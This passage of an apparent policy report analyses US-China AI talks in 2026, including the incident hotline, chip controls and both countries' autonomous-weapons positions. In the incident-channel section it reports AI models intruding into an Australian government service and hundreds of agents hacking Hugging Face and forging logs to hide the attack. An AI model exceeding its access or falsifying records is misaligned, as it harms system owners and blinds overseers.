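|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI dialogue |
| Task | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November (Xinhua); before the end of November (commerce ministry) |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Misuse and abuse of AI | Not mentioned | Xi: the two sides should prevent it together |
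| Human control | Not mentioned | Xi: the two sides should maintain it |
| Who leads | Not mentioned | Bessent and He, under the trade consultations |
| The term "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use it | The texts keep "artificial intelligence" |

The two accounts describe the dialogue and the channel in almost the same words, so officials had probably settled that language together. The lines on misuse and human control appear as Xi's own remarks about what the two sides should do, and China did not present them as something Trump had accepted. Anyone who cites September 2026 as an agreement on human control is therefore claiming more than the Chinese government did.

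In Geneva the Americans used the word "misuse" to criticise China, but in 2026 Xi used it for a danger that the two countries should face together.

A few days after the summit, a reporter asked whether the new dialogue was enough of a framework for governing AI worldwide. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The White House fact sheet's passage on AI contains no similar statement.

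### Whether the November round took place

Bessent set out American expectations on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the Shenzhen summit the following week would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also raised the prospect of the exchange on testing and human command, and warned the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

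Neither government has announced a separate session of the AI Dialogue in November. A week after the speech, there was no date for one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 19 November, China's commerce ministry reviewed recent contacts under the trade consultations. It mentioned a video meeting of the new trade council on 13 November and an upcoming meeting on agriculture, but no AI session, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*. The agricultural working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, which the ministry also announced, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*.

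There are two likely explanations: the governments counted the Shenzhen summit itself as the November round, or the session was delayed and neither side wanted to draw attention to it. The first seems somewhat more likely, because officials on both sides talked about AI in Shenzhen. It also matches how The Korea Times read the American fact sheet in September, and it fits Bessent's speech. A general breakdown in contacts can't be the reason, since other meetings under the same trade consultations went ahead in the same fortnight.

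If Shenzhen was the November round, it covered AI at the level of leaders' remarks. Xi asked for more coordination against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times. Bessent reported the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Trump told reporters in Washington on 20 November that the two presidents would create "joint guardrails", because the technology might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. In Shenzhen that same week, Trump had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA. The two statements are consistent if Trump objects only to rules from international bodies, but it is hard to know how much weight to give either. Bessent had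 expected technical experts to compare testing methods, but there is no published sign that they did.

### The subjects named so far

Neither government has published an agenda. The list below combines what Bessent has named in public with what sources told Reuters about American plans.

- Keeping powerful models away from non-state actors (Bessent, May).
- Monitoring cyberattacks that AI directs, with companies sharing information (Reuters sources, September).
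- Distillation of American models by Chinese companies (Reuters sources, September).
- Autonomous AI agents that nobody can control (Bessent, September).
- The spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors (Bessent, September).
- Testing of advanced models before release (Bessent, November).
- Keeping human judgment in command of AI (Bessent, November).

Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports the September remarks, in which Bessent presented the issues as topics that future discussions could address. All seven entries come from the American side. In public, China has discussed only the general topics of risks and benefits, misuse and human control.

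The list does not include autonomous weapons. The last entry comes closest, but Bessent was speaking of AI in general, and the same issue arises when a bank lets software approve loans. "Autonomous agents", despite the similar name, are programs that carry out long tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions, and the fear is that one will break into systems or copy itself. In Shenzhen the leaders apparently did discuss AI in military operations, but Bessent presented that as an understanding between the two presidents and did not say that the AI Dialogue would take it further.

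### What it means that the Treasury leads

It is unusual for a finance ministry to handle talks about runaway AI agents. Bessent has the job because he already manages relations with China for Trump, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* explains, and has negotiated with He Lifeng over trade for more than a year. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai noticed in May that the trade teams were coordinating the AI talks. They attributed this to convenience, because no other channel between the governments was as regular or stable. They also predicted that the talks would lean towards trade matters, such as export controls.

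Chen's sources mentioned another Chinese candidate, Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Communist Party's seven-man Standing Committee who coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors. Ding would have been a better match for the subject, but China seems to have followed protocol and chosen He Lifeng because he was Bessent's closer counterpart.

China's commerce ministry listed AI seventh in its ten-point explanation of the September consultations, after coal imports, farm products and market access for banks, and just before the extension of the trade truce. One advantage of discussing AI in the trade talks is that He Lifeng and Bessent meet often and can reach their presidents, so a technical problem does not have to wait for a special meeting on AI.

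The disadvantage is that if the trade talks fail, the AI talks could fail with them, just as the Taiwan dispute halted the arms control talks in 2024. However, the Fudan scholars' prediction has not come true in public, since export controls are not among the subjects that Bessent has named.

The US military has continued its own talks with China alongside the Treasury's. On 2 and 3 November the two defence departments held a working group on crisis communication in Washington. The Chinese account in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) mentions misunderstanding and miscalculation but not AI. Autonomous weapons could therefore be left out of both sets of talks, since there is no public evidence that the officers in the crisis talks have discussed AI.

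### The incident channel

Very little is public about the channel, and neither government has said it is operating. Journalists have compared it to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but that comparison suggests more than anyone has described so far. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted straight after the summit that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

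Bessent's November speech gave a little more detail. According to EconoTimes, either government would be able to alert the other directly and quickly to a serious incident involving its own models, so the United States would report on American models and China on Chinese ones. This would not cover a government that finds an unknown AI agent in its networks and wants to ask whose it is. It is also unclear how the rule would apply to open models, which anyone can download and run. For example, someone in Brazil might run a Chinese model that causes trouble. China's statements mention a channel for AI-related incidents but give no details.

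The rest is undefined:

- What makes an incident serious enough to report.
- Which office picks up the phone on each side, and whether someone is there at night.
- How soon a government must call, and what it must disclose.
- Whether the other side has to answer, or hold off from retaliating while it checks.
- Whether the channel covers AI in the armed forces.

Some incidents from 2026 show why these details matter. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The harm was minor, and the United States would have had no obvious reason to tell China about the incident.

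Suppose the same exercise had taken the model into a Chinese health ministry's server. Chinese defenders would see an intruder coming from an American company's computers, and from inside the network it can be hard to tell whether the intruder is American intelligence, a criminal who rented the machines, or a test that went wrong. A prompt call giving the time, the addresses and the company's name would help them a great deal, even if the model had taken nothing. If the purpose is to prevent a misunderstanding, the threshold for a call should depend more on how an incident looks to the government on the receiving end than on the amount of damage. A brief intrusion into a military network would deserve a call, while a large one at a private company often would not.

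The American government can report only the incidents it knows about, and AI companies learn of them first. Chen reports that in July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and forged logs to hide the attack. OpenAI and outside researchers described it publicly in late August. If officials had learned of it only then, their warning would have come weeks late. For the channel to work, domestic rules must therefore make companies report incidents quickly. The American proposal that companies police themselves would not obviously provide such rules. The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but its officials may be no more willing to tell Washington about an embarrassing failure.

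The receiving side would also have to believe the caller. A government caught in a deliberate cyberattack could use the channel to claim that a test had gone wrong. Sharing the model's records might prove the claim, but could also reveal how good the model is at hacking. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested to EconoTimes that the two sides start with limited technical information that gives away nothing sensitive. That is a sensible start, but in a crisis a caller would probably have to share sensitive information to be believed.

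Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example, but argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond. Officials could fix much of this with a few pages of procedure, which would require little trust and no agreement on who leads in AI.

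### What the talks are for

American specialists disagree about what the dialogue should aim to produce. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, favours mutual constraints, under which each country accepts limits because the other does. Paul Triolo, of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, emphasises crisis management and red lines that neither side should cross. Writing for Brookings, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argue for a more modest exchange of technical best practices, without negotiation. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment also prefers technical exchange without bargaining.

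MacCarthy and Schonander would limit the talks to risks that both countries share: cybersecurity threats, misuse of AI to make weapons, and failures of reliability. They would exclude export controls, policy on open models and Chinese access to American models. The logic is that neither government wants AI to help a terrorist with a pathogen, whatever the other government does. An American evaluator who has found a good way to test whether a model can give such help loses little by showing it to a Chinese colleague, and nobody has to offer anything in return.

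This works less well where caution puts a company or country at a disadvantage. A company that holds back a powerful model for three more months of testing may lose customers, and a country whose companies all do so may lose its lead. An American official therefore has good reason to ask what China will do before agreeing to anything, and could not learn that from an exchange of test methods. Mutual constraints would settle the question if each side could check on the other. But they would require a concession from Beijing, which would almost certainly ask for chips in return. Verification would also be at least as hard as for weapons, because a company can train a model in an ordinary data centre and keep it to itself.

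Triolo's approach lies somewhere in between. A hotline requires no limits on anyone's models, while red lines require both governments to refrain only from things they might refuse to do anyway. Before the talks, Triolo expected the two governments to try to agree on basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. He also thought the timing was critical and told Chen it was "now or never".

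So far the governments have gone furthest with crisis management. The incident channel is the only concrete result of the September talks, and comparing tests is still only something Bessent expects. Neither government is known to have proposed a limit on models to the other. There is some Chinese interest in constraints, or at least in how they would be applied. Shortly before the talks, a blog with ties to state media insisted that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to Chinese and American models. Trump's "joint guardrails" could also turn into mutual constraints, but two months earlier he had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was.

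The modest approach looks right for a first year, mainly because it can continue through a bad month in the wider relationship. But its supporters tend to underrate the drawback that officials who never bargain will not find out which limits the other side would accept. On weapons, that information may be more useful than a shared test.

### Chips and access to models

The two governments have kept restricting each other's technology during the talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued new rules on advanced chips. The rules restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips and servers, including in data centres abroad where they rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

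Commerce issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint. Bessent thus helped tighten the controls and then flew to China to advance the AI Dialogue. He has shown no sign of wanting to trade a looser rule for a Chinese promise on AI safety, though his role in both the controls and the dialogue could in principle let him do so. After the summit he told CNBC that a technological lead for American companies was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times.

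China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, under licence, but it has ordered few as it tries to build its own supply. Trump told reporters on 20 November that China should get only "older chips", and that selling it none would also be acceptable, though China would then make its own. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling to China and Bessent has been more hawkish, KJZZ reports, so the American position could still move in either direction.

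Access to models has become a second dispute. In June Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to help build its K3 model. The administration also pressed Anthropic to disable access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide after a hacking incident with links to China, according to the Washington Examiner. Such episodes make technical exchange harder, because evaluators have to discuss what their best models can do in order to compare tests for hacking ability, and Washington is trying to keep China from getting those models.

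China has begun to add its own export controls. From 29 December, Chinese exporters will need a permit to sell certain walking robots and their key parts and software, and restrictions on selected AI products may follow, according to the German investor report *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026).

None of this has stopped the leaders from discussing AI. In Shenzhen, three days after the chip rule, Xi did not object to any part of the dialogue and asked for closer coordination on safety. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chips and that the two sides may want to start there (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The meetings in late November were consistent with his view. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, with AI regulation reportedly among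 the subjects. The trade truce that protects the AI Dialogue expires on 10 January 2027.

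## Autonomous weapons at the United Nations and in national policy

Autonomous weapons have barely come up in the bilateral talks, at least in public, but each government has had a written position on them for years. The American position is an internal Pentagon directive. China has set out its position in papers for diplomats in Geneva, where states have discussed the subject for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries.

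### The American directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), allows the armed forces to develop and use autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them.

The Brookings glossary takes its definition of an autonomous weapon from this directive. The definition covers any weapon that selects its own targets, even if an operator can stop it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if a person has already selected the target, which can be a single object or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a type of target. For example, an officer who sends a missile after the four tanks on a certain road has selected a target, but an officer who sends it after any tank of a certain model has left the selection to the missile.

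Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous also depends on tactics. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew uses it in a way that makes its seeker likely to detect only the chosen target when it switches on. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous over an empty sea but autonomous in a crowded strait.

All these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate". The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 version, like the first, did not clarify the term, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) described the phrase as a centrepiece of the American position at the UN and thought that changing it would have been very significant.

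A commander can meet the standard without watching the weapon strike, by exercising judgment beforehand in studying the area, choosing the munition and limiting where and for how long it may search for targets. The weapon must then finish within those limits, break off or ask the operator for more input. In June 2026, a Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the directive maintains that a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such rule, and under its definition, autonomous weapons need no operator once someone has switched them on.

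The review has two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and has passed a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon reaches the troops, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research, and the three officials examine test results, operator training and a full legal review. If the algorithms or the intended targets change substantially, the review starts again.

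Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and so are supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles, like the Phalanx gun. The directive doesn't apply to mines or cyber weapons at all. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the process is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss any particular weapon, so it is unclear whether the officials have ever rejected one.

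### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still the latest one that China or anyone else can read.

American specialists disagree about how much the directive should change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the chain of software that finds targets and assigns weapons to them as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers a smaller update. The CSIS proposal would bring targeting software, where much of the current risk lies, under the directive. It would also move the American definition further from the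 Chinese one, which is about armed platforms.

The June memorandum also rescinds the national security memorandum of October 2024 "and associated guidance", a change that has received less attention. That guidance almost certainly includes the framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from critical steps in a president's nuclear decision. The new memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though its classified annex may. Congress's December 2024 statement of policy still stands, as does whatever the armed forces do in practice, but the clearest public prohibition supporting the American side of the Lima statement seems to be gone.

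The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says a new chapter on the future of targeting anticipates systems in which AI, rather than a human as at present, starts an action and a human monitors it. The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The reply is compatible with the chapter because it describes current practice rather than future systems, though a Chinese planner would probably pay more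 attention to the chapter.

Autonomous weapons policy is also contested within the United States. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a new policy that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March. The article's title indicates that a Senate panel has since approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

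### China's two classes of weapon

China gave its fullest account in a *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it submitted to the CCW's group of governmental experts. It proposes to sort autonomous weapons into an unacceptable class, which states would ban, and an acceptable class, which they would regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- Lethality: it carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
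- Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns by itself and extends its abilities beyond what humans expect.

China calls for a legal ban on weapons with all five characteristics, modeled on the CCW's protocol against blinding lasers. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the meetings, also understood China to mean that a weapon must have all five, and noted that other countries' proposals defined unacceptable weapons differently. China's list is open-ended, because it says the characteristics include "but [are] not limited to" these five, and adding a sixth requirement would further reduce the number of weapons covered.

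Probably no army would want such a weapon, because it would have no off switch and would be as dangerous to its owner's troops as to the enemy. The law of war also already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. China would therefore give up almost nothing by accepting the ban, and its support for one is weak evidence of what the People's Liberation Army intends to build. The proposal still has some value, because even a narrow binding ban would be a treaty that states could widen later.

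China would accept highly autonomous weapons provided that they stay under human control, that people can suspend them at any time and that they comply with the law of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Each country would decide how to regulate these weapons. China warns that broader prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence. It also wants the experts to distinguish offensive systems from defensive ones, and those aimed at equipment from those aimed at people. It supports exchanges on reducing risk through case studies and scenario workshops. These formats would suit a bilateral group well.

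According to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, China had put forward the same five features in 2018, before the two classes existed, as its definition of lethal autonomous weapons as a whole. Under that definition, a weapon with an off switch did not count as a lethal autonomous weapon.

People often describe China as wanting to ban the use of autonomous weapons but not their development. This description comes from April 2018, when its delegation in Geneva backed a short protocol against using fully autonomous weapons and made clear that the ban would cover only use. The 2022 paper would prohibit unacceptable weapons without separating use from development, and it asks countries for "self-restraint" in research. Whether the ban covers development makes little practical difference, because nearly everything a military might want to develop belongs in the acceptable class.

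China's more recent *Working paper* (2025) is even vaguer. It names the CCW as the most appropriate forum and calls for consensus and a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns. It mentions neither the five characteristics nor a ban.

### A weapon that the operator can recall

A soldier might launch a loitering munition towards a square of countryside ten kilometres across. The munition uses a camera and software to detect one model of tank, and when it finds one, it dives on it. The soldier has a screen and a button to call off the attack, but does not have to approve it.

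Under the American directive, this is an autonomous weapon because the soldier chose a type of target rather than a particular tank. The button does not change this classification. The munition would also need both stages of senior review because it is not defending a ship or a base.

This munition falls outside China's unacceptable class for at least two reasons: the soldier can stop it, and it attacks only one kind of object. If it complies with the law of war, it belongs in the acceptable class, and China would let the country that owns it regulate it. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree that "autonomous weapons" need strict rules but disagree about whether those rules would apply to this munition.

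If the munition has no radio link, or the enemy jams it, the American classification stays the same. China's proposed ban still doesn't cover the munition, because it isn't indiscriminate and doesn't learn. But it no longer counts as acceptable under the Chinese scheme either, because nobody can suspend it. The scheme therefore has no category for this weapon, although such munitions exist. Israel's Harpy, which hunts radars, is close to it.

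| Weapon | US directive (2023) | Chinese paper (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that a distant pilot aims and fires | Not autonomous | Remote-controlled, not autonomous |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode, which a sailor can stop | Autonomous, exempt from senior review | Probably acceptable |
| Tank-hunting munition with a recall button | Autonomous, needs senior review | Acceptable, if lawful |
| The same munition with no radio link | Autonomous, needs senior review | In neither class |
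| Weapon that nobody can stop, that attacks anyone and that teaches itself | Autonomous, should fail the review | Unacceptable |

### What each country is building

On 30 September 2026, less than a week after Xi's visit to Washington, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The team in charge plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and to have an initial capability by 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities".

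The command doesn't exist yet. Trump could probably create it under existing law, but the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate committee has included a similar command in its defence bill, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the head of the House committee has shown signs of doubt. Without waiting for Congress, the army's acting secretary in October ordered an army command for autonomous systems and faster delivery of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance equipment by the 2028 budget year.

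The word "autonomous" has a much looser meaning in these names than in the directive. "Unmanned capabilities" include drones flown by pilots on the ground, and a self-steering supply boat isn't a weapon. Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how many of the planned systems would select their own targets.

Oversight of the Pentagon's AI projects hasn't kept up with their development. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the ten identify targets automatically. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches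 those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The survey was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage, but it gives a rare view of how individual projects apply American policy.

China publishes nothing like these memos and audits about its own armed forces. Its military writers call the next form of war "intelligentised", meaning that AI will shape every part of it. At the parade in Beijing in September 2025, the army showed uncrewed combat aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines, but a parade can't show whether such machines choose their own targets. China has no known equivalent of the Autonomous Warfare Command, though foreigners might not hear of a comparable reorganisation for some time. Trump's June memorandum says that unnamed competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gives no evidence.

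The best evidence of how the United States uses military AI comes from the war with Iran. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day, and the United States and Israel have used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Iran and Gaza, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Guardian. A thousand targets in a day averages about one every minute and a half. That pace shows why the amount of checking behind each approval matters, though it doesn't prove that anyone approved a strike in ninety seconds, since staff may have prepared many of the targets weeks ahead and many officers work in parallel. In Minab, a strike on an elementary school next to a naval base killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon opened an investigation but has not disclosed what part, if any, software played.

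If an officer approved each target, all these strikes lie outside the category that the UN has spent a decade discussing.

### Votes and declarations

In 2023 the UN General Assembly took up autonomous weapons separately from the CCW. On 1 November its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution that stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The vote was 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The United States voted in favour, Russia voted against and China abstained.

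China had called for a binding ban, yet it abstained on a resolution that only requested a report, most likely because of the forum. A majority can pass a text in the General Assembly, while any member can block one in the CCW, which China has consistently preferred. Russia's delegate objected on similar grounds, saying the resolution undermined the work in Geneva.

The American position has since hardened. The Assembly passed further resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2024 and 2025, and the United States reportedly opposed the 2025 resolution. In December 2025 it also voted against two related texts, described in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. One of them, on military AI in general, did little more than arrange informal exchanges in Geneva and passed by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions. China neither opposed it nor abstained.

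The other resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and passed by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among the nine, but China was not. The resolution covers far more of the nuclear command chain than the Lima statement. The American government had already promised most of what it demanded in 2022, so the American vote can't simply reflect a wish to automate. The resolution also tied the demand to abolishing nuclear weapons, which nuclear powers usually resist, and the Trump administration dislikes UN rules on technology in general.

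In October 2026 the First Committee approved another resolution, which called for the negotiation of an instrument on autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counted 163 states in support but did not list them, so it is unclear whether the United States or China supported the resolution.

Outside the UN, both countries endorsed a general call to action at the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in February 2023. China declined to endorse a more specific text in Seoul in 2024, and neither country endorsed the one from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The American Political Declaration of 2023 sets out the Pentagon's own practice in a form other states can adopt. It calls for testing, training, legal review and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves, but is not binding. More than fifty governments endorsed it, but China has not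 joined.

The two governments have partly switched positions. In 2023 the United States promoted international texts on military AI while China held back. By the end of 2025 the United States was voting with Russia against even mild texts, and China could look cooperative by not objecting.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for the conference they hold every five years. Their expert group had already agreed on the elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The conference had to decide what to do with those elements. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty finished by the end of the year.

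Nearly 100 countries supported negotiations on a binding ban, according to the Swissinfo report *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish the negotiations within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine, which also drew on The Guardian. The United States proposed taking five years to agree on a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states have negotiated whole treaties in 15 months.

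The United States wanted a non-binding agreement. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* lists it with Russia among the opponents of binding rules, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds Israel. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, so the American position was less isolated than some headlines suggested.

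Russia delayed the conference more than any other country. It raised procedural objections from the first day, so several formal meetings had to be cancelled. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. On the last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of states not party to the treaty.

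The Guardian listed China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were at least open to one. That grouping is loose, because it also includes European and NATO states, several of which the same article names as opponents of binding law. But it fits what China has said since 2018. Supporting a protocol was also easy for China in November, because Russia's objections were enough to prevent one, and China's own definition would not cover its weapons if one passed. The conference was therefore a poor test of whether China would accept a binding rule that restricted it.

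On 21 November, the delegates gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the result a significant achievement, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", while the ICRC saw a missed opportunity. All three descriptions seem fair, because the experts may now write a text, which is new, but Russia, the United States or any other member can still block it in 2028.

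The American delegation also mentioned the Shenzhen summit, which took place during the conference, and told the other states that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. This seems to be the only time either government has publicly named autonomous weapons as a subject of the leaders' talks. The statement is known only from press accounts.

### What each government means by human control

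The United States and China both hold that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for what the weapons do. Neither wants a general ban, and both regard highly autonomous weapons as a legitimate part of national defence. Both also want people to be able to switch a weapon off. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI include the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, and China accepts a weapon only if people can suspend it.

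The two countries disagree mainly about when a human has to act. The American standard of "judgment" can be met before launch, so a munition that flies on alone for an hour may satisfy it. China's standard of "control" requires that someone be able to suspend the weapon at any time during the mission. Read literally, the Chinese standard is stricter for any weapon that loses contact with its operator. That could be a large share of autonomous weapons in a war over Taiwan, where both sides would jam each other's radios. But the American standard is an order to the Pentagon's own staff. China has published no equivalent for its army, and its standard comes from a proposal to other countries.

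Neither government has committed to having a person check each target before an attack, which is probably what many people understand by "human control". A draft of the Geneva text required a human to check targets that AI had identified. In September 2026, the American and Russian delegations removed that requirement during about 15 hours of editing, according to RBC-Ukraine. That same month, while visiting Trump at the White House, Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

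The dispute over binding law matters less in bilateral talks than in Geneva, because an understanding between the two countries would almost certainly be non-binding, as the Lima statement was. The United States could still oppose a treaty, and China could still support one. The difference over definitions would arise in any talks. If the two countries promised human control of "autonomous weapons" without agreeing on what the term means, the US promise would cover thousands of munitions, while China could maintain that its own covered only weapons that nobody intends to build.

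## The November 2026 understanding on humans in military decisions

The only known understanding between the two governments on AI in conventional warfare comes from a CNBC interview with Scott Bessent on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI, and he presented this as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. The understanding covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but Bessent described it in three ways that don't require the same thing.

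### What each side has reported

Bessent travelled to Asia with Trump, according to Mint, so he was well placed to learn what the presidents had said. The White House has added very little. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*, for The Epoch Times, that the White House's rapid-response account on X posted the clip with his main sentence, but that the White House did not answer a request for comment.

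Trump's reported remarks are vaguer and don't mention armed forces. On the day of the meeting he told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on AI. When asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026). He told Fox News that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though he would oppose any that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". The "joint guardrails" he announced the next day could include a rule on military decisions, but KJZZ found no details of them. In September, by contrast, he had said he expected no moves towards guardrails, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

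China's account does not mention military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. Its sentence on AI, which Global Times also carried, reports only Xi's call for coordination on safety and human control, without Trump's answer. Xi had used much the same words in Washington two months earlier, as Stan reported in *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

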